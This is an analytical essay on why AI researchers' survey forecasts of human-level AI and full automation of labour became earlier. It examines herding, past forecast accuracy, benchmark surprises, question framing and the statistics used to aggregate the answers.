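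Some known gaps in the sample count against this explanation because they would make the forecast dates later, not earlier. In its FAQ, AI Impacts reports that researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond in 2023 as the average person invited, so a more representative sample would have given an earlier date. According to Portfolio.hu, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round because those companies now publish less at the venues that supply the invitations. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, this would have made the 2024 date later. But these biases affect the trend only if they changed between rounds, and some may have.

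### Herding: people followed other people

Herding means basing a forecast on other people's forecasts instead of one's own evidence. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* raises this concern. Its author suspects that few people who give a date for advanced AI have formed their own view. If so, they treat each other's dates as separate evidence when all of their knowledge may come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The author expects this to make people overconfident, because they keep hearing the same view. It may also lead people who talk to each other often to settle on similar dates for no good reason.

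The post describes an online community in which people often ask one another for their dates, and its author suspects this effect but gives no data. Still, the argument could apply to ESPAI respondents. Few of them had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most had little thinking of their own to rely on. By October 2023, there had also been a year of intense publicity about AI. A researcher who had never considered the question could easily have come to believe that serious people now expected human-level AI soon.

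ESPAI's earlier results are one possible source of herding. According to AI Impacts, the survey's first round became the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the invitations link to past surveys. A respondent could therefore look up the previous date before answering. But the previous date was about 2060 in October 2023 and 2047 in December 2024, so copying it would have kept the forecast near the old date each time. If herding explains the shift, respondents must have been following other sources, such as well-known researchers, company leaders or forecasting platforms.

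Herding is easy to confuse with common exposure, in which many people respond separately to the same event or publicity. Suppose a thousand researchers each try ChatGPT in December 2022 and decide that AI is further along than they had thought. Their forecasts move together, but nobody has copied anyone. This is recognition if the researchers share evidence about what AI can do, but it is much closer to herding if they share only the publicity, since a thousand people repeating one newspaper's impression add little to that newspaper's evidence. News coverage usually contains both evidence and publicity, which makes the two hard to separate.

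Possible herding also makes agreement between methods weaker evidence. Surveys and forecasting platforms use different procedures, but their participants may read the same reports and listen to the same people. If they do, two matching shifts provide less evidence than two independent ones, though usually more than one alone.

### How to weigh an observation

Since all four explanations allow for earlier dates, the bare fact that dates became earlier can't decide between them. The standard way to weigh an observation is to ask how probable it would be if one explanation were true, and how probable it would be if another were true. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio. To compare recognition with herding, it is

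P(observation if recognition is true) / P(observation if herding is true)

A ratio above 1 favours recognition, a ratio below 1 favours herding, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Multiplying the prior odds of recognition against herding by the ratio gives the new odds.

If, for illustration, a forecast has a 0.8 probability of moving ten years earlier under recognition and a 0.5 probability under herding, the ratio is 1.6. Someone who considers only these two explanations and began with even odds should raise the probability of recognition from 50% to about 62%, and someone who began at 25% should raise it to about 35%. The shift is likely under recognition, but it is weak evidence for recognition because herding would often produce it too.

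The same observation can help distinguish one pair of explanations but not another. If researchers who answered two rounds brought their dates forward by as much as the whole sample did, one might give this result a probability of 0.6 under recognition and only 0.1 under composition, since composition alone would leave each person's date unchanged. That ratio of 6 would raise the probability of recognition, compared with composition, from 50% to about 86%. But herding would also lead the same people to bring their dates forward. If the result also has a probability of 0.6 under herding, the ratio is 1, and the result doesn't help distinguish recognition from herding.

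An observation can be informative even if it is improbable. If a detailed pattern has a probability of 0.10 under one explanation and 0.02 under another, observing it favors the first by a ratio of 5 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than the ten-year shift in the first example.

Ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each explanation. The falls in the HLMI and FAOL dates are not independent, because the same events and publicity preceded both, and AI Impacts drew both groups of respondents from the same sample. Multiplying two ratios of 1.6 would give about 2.6, which would overstate the case for recognition.

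The probabilities are also matters of judgement, and people can easily choose them to suit a conclusion they already hold. It helps to write down what to expect under each explanation before looking at the results. The table does this for six kinds of evidence, assuming in each case that the explanation accounts for most of the shift. Where two cells in a row are similar, that evidence can't do much to distinguish between those two explanations.

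| Evidence | Recognition | Measurement | Composition | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved forecasts (those whose dates have passed) | Before the shift, events had arrived sooner than people forecast | No particular pattern | No particular pattern | No particular pattern, and the new dates may prove too early |
| Both framings | Dates move earlier in both | The shift is much larger in one framing, or depends on the calculation | Dates move earlier in both | Dates move earlier in both |
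| Repeat respondents | The same people give earlier dates | Individual answers change a lot, but in both directions | The same people keep roughly the same dates | The same people give earlier dates, especially if they follow the public debate |
| Timing | Dates move soon after AI does something people did not expect yet | Dates move when the wording or the calculation changes | Dates move when the invitation list or the response rate changes | Dates move after publicity or prominent forecasts, even without new results |
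| Task pattern | Dates move most for tasks on which AI has beaten expectations, and for milestones that depend on them | Dates move most for distant and vaguely defined milestones | Dates move most where new and old respondents disagree | Dates move most for the milestones that people discuss in public |
| Spread | Most people move earlier, but they may still disagree widely | Answers vary widely in every round | The mix of early and late dates changes as groups grow or shrink | Answers gather around well-known dates |

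## Whether progress really outran expectations

Resolved forecasts can show whether AI had already beaten researchers' predictions by October 2023, when most of the shift had taken place. Nobody can check an HLMI forecast of 2061 or 2042 yet, but ESPAI has included questions about narrower tasks since 2016, and other projects have collected forecasts of test scores that resolved within a few years.

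### The 2016 forecasts were about right

Levermore (2023) scored the first ESPAI round in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He used the median fixed-probabilities answers for all 32 narrow tasks, because the fixed-years answers start at ten years and none could be checked yet. ESPAI allows a lab up to a year to build the system for a feasible task, so in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, he could judge forecasts that looked five and a half years ahead. He counted a task as achieved if someone had publicly shown an AI system doing it.

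Levermore estimated the chance the experts gave each milestone and added up the chances, counting a milestone with a 30% chance as 0.3. The sum, about 9, is the number of milestones the experts expected to be met. He judged that 10 had been met, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15 because several verdicts are debatable.

Nine and ten are close, but a group could expect nine milestones and then see ten completely different ones. Levermore therefore also calculated a Brier score, which Metaculus describes as the mean squared error of a forecast. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score over n events is

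((p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²) / n

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance adds 0.01 to the sum if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

The 2016 experts scored 0.21, where lower is better. To see whether their forecasts were too slow or too fast, Levermore lengthened or shortened all their predicted waits by the same factor and scored them again. Lengthening the waits by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and shortening them by that factor worsened it to 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 for longer waits and 0.24 for shorter ones. Every change made the score worse, so the experts as a group were about right on the overall pace.

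The score says less about their ability to pick which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and his table allows a reader to redo the sum. If the experts had given all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, which is their own average, they would have scored about 0.215, almost exactly what they did score. The rounding is partly to blame. Six tasks that he rounded down to 10% had happened, and they make up about 70% of the total error:

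- making a video of a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining an AI's moves in a game

The experts had expected each of the six to take ten years. Levermore concludes that AI progress in text and coding was faster than they predicted, while progress in games and robotics was slower.

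In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander graded the same forecasts separately and reached the same verdict, "just right". He compared the year each milestone arrived with the year by which the experts gave it an even chance, and counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% range. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, though the experts had been 90% sure that it would have by then.

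These results are evidence against the simplest explanation of the shift, that AI has progressed faster than researchers expected in every area since 2016. If it had, the 2016 forecasts would have looked too slow overall by early 2023, and they did not. But errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so progress could have surprised a researcher who worked on language and disappointed one who worked on robots.

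### The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too slow

Most of the shift in the HLMI date came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so researchers' expectations in 2022 matter more. Alexander graded that round too, and by his count AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than the 2022 respondents had forecast.

The nine-to-nil result was certain in advance. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too fast. His other finding is much better evidence: the respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

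AI had already reached some of those milestones when the survey opened. In 2019, a poker program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. Perhaps being asked when something will happen is confusing if it already has. But Alexander also lists five milestones that ChatGPT reached within months of the survey's close, where there was no such confusion. Respondents had expected those five to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

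Alexander suspects that respondents in any year name a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible task. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a task moved three years later, about half the six-year shift expected if everyone had given the same wait both times. The 2016 panel expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he counts as exactly right. The 2022 panel had six more years of evidence but predicted 2025.

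If he is right, the shift in forecasts still reflected recognition of progress, but partly of progress that had already happened. Researchers who didn't know in 2022 that AI could already win at poker could revise their forecasts without any acceleration. They only needed to find out what existing systems could do, and ChatGPT made that easy for anyone with a web browser.

Other forecasts from the same period also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. They included MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. The forecasters gave a range of possible scores with a probability for each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting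 and Scenario Analysis* quotes Steinhardt as saying that results on benchmarks such as MATH fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning that AI scored higher than the forecasters had thought at all likely.

Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, and the forecasts were again too low. According to the same review, superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt came closest. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' had not.

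*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranks the groups differently, with experts underestimating progress even more than the forecasters. Its examples, history essays and easily googled questions, come from ESPAI's task list, so its "experts" are probably the 2022 survey respondents, not the researchers in Steinhardt's exercise. Both accounts agree that experts and forecasters underestimated progress.

### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

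The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a fairer comparison of the two groups because both answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

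Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and the Olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
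|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

FRI reports that the models scored significantly higher than participants had anticipated on all three tests. The low probabilities alone don't show this, because a forecaster can also give a result a low probability by expecting too much progress. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters every time, but they still gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance.

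The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology, so their error about AI was not part of a general habit of underestimating technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters. The real figure was 0.01 million.

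It didn't make the experts better forecasters overall, either, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. FRI attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. For the AI benchmarks, though, assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts.

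The Olympiad result came too late to influence any ESPAI round so far. The errors in Steinhardt's first contest and the tasks ChatGPT completed came early enough to influence the 2023 round. These earlier results support recognition as an explanation for the fall in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, at least for language and mathematics, but they don't show how many 2023 respondents had them in mind.

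### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One set of forecasts for 2025 suggests that some people's expectations caught up with progress after those misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks and finds that they were "basically right" on two. One was FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score at the start was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The other was RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering.

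Respondents expected a score of 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. Epoch AI called this fairly close when it had the result as 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubles the error. Respondents were fairly close on a test of fixing software bugs, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. These errors are all much smaller than the ones from 2021 and 2022, although in the large ones respondents again underestimated progress.

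The experts in another FRI project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), did worse. LEAP puts the same kinds of question to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI notes that the benchmark's problems change over time, so a later system could score lower on a newer set, but the forecast question will still resolve at 33% or more. It concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

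Todd, who also sits on the LEAP panel, extended the comparison to October 2026. Some of his examples are below. The METR time horizon, named after the research organisation that measures it, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
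| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

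Todd's figure of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro is well above the 33% that FRI reports for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the two refer to different problems or systems. Both figures are much higher than the forecasts.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast shows how much the choice of forecaster matters. The respondents in Epoch AI's comparison expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had more evidence when he made his LEAP forecast in August 2025, yet he expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He says he was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

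Mathematics produced the largest miss. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the result and may need several years to do so. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at only 7%. LEAP's experts had been more open to the idea. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

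The 2054 date is also strange when compared with the HLMI forecasts. The 2023 round put the same achievement 27 years away, in about 2050, so the forecast in this field moved later, if anything, while the HLMI date moved five years earlier. The 2054 date is also twelve years after the 2024 round's date for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task can by definition do mathematics.

### Company leaders were too fast

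Leaders of AI companies mostly erred the other way, predicting progress slightly too early. According to Todd, someone who expected what they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months would have done well. A delay of up to a year is short, but something promised in six months that arrives in eighteen has taken three times as long. With the same proportional error, something predicted in ten years would arrive twenty years late.

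*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was also somewhat too fast overall. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. He points out that it described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which they expected to run faster than their median forecast. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

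*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On the questions resolved so far, outcomes have tended to fall between the two, closer to the leaders' view. But bullish views have not always been a reliable guide. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.22. He was more accurate where he knew the area or could extend a measured trend than where he relied on conversations with a few bullish experts.

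### Researchers had felt progress speed up before

Most respondents in 2023 thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. Grace and colleagues report that most respondents in the earlier rounds had said the same:

| Round | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

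The highest figure comes from 2016, before anyone had built a large language model. Deep learning, the neural-network method behind most recent AI, would have spread during the later part of many 2016 respondents' careers. Two-thirds of the respondents had seen progress speed up, but as a group they still forecast HLMI for 2061.

The changes in these answers from round to round don't follow the HLMI date either. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who had seen an acceleration rose by only four percentage points, while the HLMI date became twelve or thirteen years earlier. If a general sense of faster progress were driving the dates, these answers would probably have changed more.

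However, the question records only which half was faster, not by how much, so a researcher who saw a slight acceleration in 2022 and an enormous one in 2023 would give the same answer both times. It also covers only the respondent's own area, so someone who works on robot grasping could be amazed by ChatGPT and still truthfully report that grasping had progressed no faster than before.

### What benchmark scores say about human-level AI

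Most of the clear misses concern benchmarks, and a sceptic can accept all of them without expecting HLMI any sooner. Benchmarks consist of well-defined problems whose answers a computer or an examiner can check. Much paid work isn't like that, and HLMI covers all paid work, including physical work.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, supports this objection. It examined forecasts from a Metaculus tournament about AI with cash prizes. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Someone who looked only at the benchmark forecasts would wrongly conclude that the whole field had outrun expectations.

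The scale used to report benchmark scores can also exaggerate a forecasting error, which Todd says he used to overlook. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and reaches 4% after one year. A forecaster who adds two points a year will predict 10% for year four, while one who doubles the score each year will predict 32%. Both forecasts fit the first year, but they end up 22 points apart. A miss of that size may reflect a poor choice of curve more than a sudden leap in AI.

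Revenue is harder to dismiss than exam results, because companies and individuals pay for what a system does for them. Forecasters also underestimated revenue in 2026. But Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none.

Faster progress on benchmarks may not bring HLMI closer, because the date of HLMI depends on the last task AI learns to do. If AI is years ahead of expectations in coding but behind them in folding laundry, laundry matters more to that date. Levermore found roughly this pattern in 2023, with text and code ahead of schedule and robotics behind. On this reasoning, a researcher could be astonished by GPT-4 without changing her HLMI forecast.

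She would have a good reason to move it if she thought that AI systems would soon speed up AI research, since faster research would bring the lagging tasks forward too. Much of the disagreement is about this. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. METR reports that they disagreed significantly about what such measurements imply. Some people argue that automated AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic.

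Many LEAP experts evidently think AI can score high on tests and still be far from doing whole jobs well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050. The question excludes robots, and when the panel answered it in 2026, AI had already passed their earlier forecasts for programming. The experts either had good reasons to discount the programming benchmark or were slow to revise their forecasts.

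Benchmark surprises are thus good evidence that AI progressed faster than expected in particular fields, but more doubtful evidence that HLMI is closer. Researchers may still have shortened their HLMI forecasts because of such results, whether or not the inference was sound.

### Which forecasts people choose to score

A person who has just been surprised is more likely to look for past forecasts that were wrong. If people write about the misses and ignore the forecasts that came true, the published record will show surprise even if forecasters did well on average.

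A dispute over Metaculus's record shows how much the choice of questions can matter. One analysis found that the community's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.237, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions. Its own review covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date, and found that the forecasts comfortably beat simple baselines. Metaculus had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the analysis on Open Philanthropy's site reached much the same one, and also found that the AI forecasts were still worse than the site's average on all subjects.

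The studies of AI progress differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Levermore scored every narrow task in the 2016 survey, so he couldn't choose among them, and he found the experts about right. In Steinhardt's contests and the XPT, the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, so they couldn't have picked the misses afterwards. They could still have picked subjects where a surprise was likely. Question writers are drawn to benchmarks on which AI does badly and researchers are trying hard to improve, and scores tend to jump under those conditions. Todd's study is the most exposed, because he chose his examples in hindsight. He did include his own forecasts, good and bad, and reports that three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow.

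Scoring forecasts before their deadline creates another bias. If a forecaster says that AI will reach some score by the end of 2026 and AI reaches it in April, anyone can mark the forecast as too slow then, but nobody can be sure that AI will miss the score until the year is over. Todd was writing in October, so several of his end-of-year comparisons could already count as too slow but not yet as too fast. He thinks one of his own forecasts, that frontier AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, could still prove too high.

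The Olympiad question in the XPT has the same weakness, since forecasters had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, and the question resolved when it did. Steinhardt's contests avoid this because he fixed the date of each reading in advance, so a low score would have counted as much as a high one. His results are therefore better evidence of surprise than a list of milestones that came early. More XPT questions with fixed dates come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

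## Whether wording and calculation produced the shift

Researchers' forecasts depend strongly on the form of the question, whatever they learned between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, the half of respondents given fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as the half given fixed probabilities, who put it 17 years away.

This difference appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski lists for the 2023 round, before anyone fits a curve to them. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the fixed-years half, the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, which is 20 percentage points lower for the same date. The form of the question affected the answers about as much as the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which included the release of ChatGPT. Over those months, the group's probability of HLMI by 2047 rose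 by roughly 17 points.

Questions about jobs show the same effect. The median fixed-years respondent gave even odds that the job of retail salesperson would be fully automated by 2043. About 85% of respondents in the other half put even odds at 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years framing also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, though they give the size of the HLMI gap only for 2023.

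### Why full automation comes so much later than HLMI

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 56 years in the 2024 round. This gap also appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 sample, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years half, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

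Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team still considered the cause unclear after the 2024 round, though differences in definition and question format may contribute.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers the explanation that full automation of labor (FAOL) requires economic deployment as well as capability. This conflicts with the questionnaire, where both questions ask about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have misread the question and considered deployment anyway, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy. The survey did not check for this.

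Another possible reason is that only HLMI respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. When Adamczewski reruns the original method, the HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, while the FAOL forecast reaches only 20% in 2051. If the assumption were the only difference between the questions, the probability of FAOL by 2051 would be at least the probability of HLMI by that year multiplied by the chance that science avoids major disruption. That chance could then be no higher than about 40% (0.20 / 0.50), so respondents would have to expect, on average, at least about a 60% chance of a major disruption to science by 2051. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average researcher is, so the assumption probably explains only part of the gap.

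The order of the questions may matter more. FAOL respondents first gave dates for four jobs and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. HLMI respondents were not asked to name one. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations named into categories, and the most common were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just said that mathematicians will keep their jobs for 80 years can't consistently say that all jobs will be automated sooner.

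Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. A person might believe a machine could do each thing a surgeon does, yet doubt that it could do the whole job. Read strictly, the definitions count the whole job as a task, but respondents may not read them that way.

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski tested any of these explanations. AI Impacts could test two of them in a future round by asking a random group of HLMI respondents about the four jobs first and giving a random group of FAOL respondents the assumption about science.

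### What cancels between two rounds

These effects make a single date unreliable, but a bias that adds the same number of years in both rounds does not affect the difference between them. The bias would have to change by 13 years between rounds to produce a 13-year fall if nobody had changed their mind.

A change in wording could produce the shift, but the questions have hardly changed. Respondents might still read the same words differently. After a year of using chatbots, a researcher who reads "every task" may picture tasks done at a computer and overlook physical work such as plumbing. The FAOL date also fell, and this narrow reading is less likely there because respondents had just thought about truck drivers and surgeons.

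A different mix of framings would also change the bias. The 2023 HLMI sample contained 875 fixed-probabilities answers and 837 fixed-years answers. The two groups' waits were 17 years apart, so moving one percentage point of the sample from one framing to the other changes the result by about two months. In 2022, with 461 HLMI answers, chance could easily have moved the split up to five points away from even. Based on the 2023 figures, that would change the result by less than a year.

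Grace and colleagues also entered "never" answers differently in the two rounds, but they found that the exact number of years they used for these answers in 2023 did not affect their results.

A bias that grows with the horizon cancels only partly. Suppose researchers really expect HLMI in T₁ years in one round and in T₂ years in the next, and the wording multiplies both waits by m. The fall that the survey records is

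m × T₁ − m × T₂ = m × (T₁ − T₂)

A stable multiplier m can exaggerate a fall in the wait but can't create one. If m is 2, a real fall of 6 years appears in the survey as 12, and a wait that hasn't changed still appears unchanged. The percentage fall is the same whatever the value of m.

Since 2022, the FAOL wait has stayed at roughly four times the HLMI wait (3.8 times in 2022, 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024). The gap between them nearly halved over the same period, from about 105 years to 56, but the ratios don't support the idea that researchers now see the two milestones as closer together. The 48-year fall in the FAOL date in 2023 is also less remarkable given that both waits fell by about 35%. The ratio isn't fixed, though, as it was only 2.7 in 2016, when 97 people received the FAOL question.

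### How a few percentage points become decades

A simple curve shows why distant dates move so far. Suppose that in every year in which a milestone has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. This is called a constant hazard. If the hazard rate is λ, the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

and the median wait, at which this probability reaches 50%, is ln 2 / λ, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a forecaster gives a probability p that the milestone arrives within 40 years, that one answer fixes the whole curve, and the median wait is

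40 × ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

| Probability within 40 years | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 20% | 124 years |
| 25% | 96 years |
| 50% | 40 years |
| 60% | 30 years |

Raising the probability from 20% to 25% brings the median 28 years closer, or between five and six years per percentage point. Raising it from 50% to 60% brings the median only 10 years closer, or about one year per percentage point.

The early part of the real forecasts resembles this curve. A constant hazard with a median wait of 93 years gives a 10% chance after 14 years, and the 2023 forecast for FAOL also reached 10% after 14 years, in 2037. The later part differs because some respondents think FAOL will never come or will take many centuries, and their answers hold down the average for a very long time. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL forecast reaches 50% in 2110 but 80% only in 2843, whereas a constant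 hazard with the same 50% date would reach 80% in the 2220s.

Under the constant-hazard curve, the fall in the median FAOL wait between the two rounds, from 142 years to 93, raises the probability of FAOL within 40 years from 18% to 26%. The fall in the median HLMI wait, from 37 years to 24, raises the probability of HLMI within 40 years from 53% to 69%. The 40-year probability therefore rose more for HLMI (16 points) than for FAOL (8 points), even though the HLMI date moved by only 13 years and the FAOL date moved by 48.

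### Dates beyond the last question

FAOL has a further problem because the fixed-years half was not asked about anything more than 50 years away. A respondent who gave the median answers that Adamczewski lists for this half would put the probability at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 158 years. A constant-hazard curve through the same 10% at 50 years gives 2% after 10 years and 4% after 20, only about two percentage points above the respondent's answers, but it doesn't reach 50% until 329 years.

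The two curves are almost the same over the period the respondent was thinking about, yet their medians are 171 years apart. Even if the same formula is used in every round, a slight change in answers about the next 20 years changes the fitted shape and can move the distant median by decades.

The fixed-probabilities half avoids the problem because those respondents name the 50% year themselves. Their average wait for FAOL still fell by 37.5 years between 2022 and 2023. For the occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated, the average wait for a 50% chance of automation also fell, by 31.7 years, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 59. Extrapolation therefore can't fully explain the fall in the FAOL date, though the intervals around both figures are too wide to support the exact figure of 48 years.

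### What happens when someone changes the calculation

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) announced Adamczewski's study along with new open-source code that anyone can use to repeat the analysis. Adamczewski changed the type of curve, the way of combining people, and the separation of HLMI from FAOL. His preferred result looks very different from the published ones:

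| What he calculated from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, his method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The type of curve makes almost no difference. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three points, and he also tried two other standard families. He criticises the original rule for choosing the best fit, which minimises squared errors. That rule treats a miss of five percentage points the same whether the respondent said 50% or 99%, although the second miss is a much larger change in the odds. He prefers log loss. If a respondent gave a probability p and the curve gives q, log loss adds

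−(p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q))

for each point, which heavily penalises a curve that is nearly certain when the respondent was not. By his informal estimate, the original rule fits more than 15% of responses extremely badly. Yet the aggregate hardly moves when he corrects this, and he says he does not fully understand why. One likely reason is that in the bad fits he examined, the worst point was always the 10% or 90% answer and never the 50% one, so the errors were largest away from the year that people quote.

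Taking the median instead of the mean matters more, at least at the ends of the forecast. Suppose five people give a milestone probabilities of 0%, 1%, 4%, 40% and 90% by 2040. Their mean is 27% and their median is 4%. FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060 follow much the same pattern, with a large majority near zero and a few very high, so the median starts lower than the mean. For later years, most people give high probabilities, but a minority still give low ones, which pulls the mean below the median. This is why Adamczewski's forecast takes only 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, while the original FAOL forecast takes almost 800.

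He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. The median can also exaggerate changes over time. For 2080 and 2100, FAOL respondents form two camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so the median can jump from one camp to the other after only a few people change sides, while the mean would move slightly.

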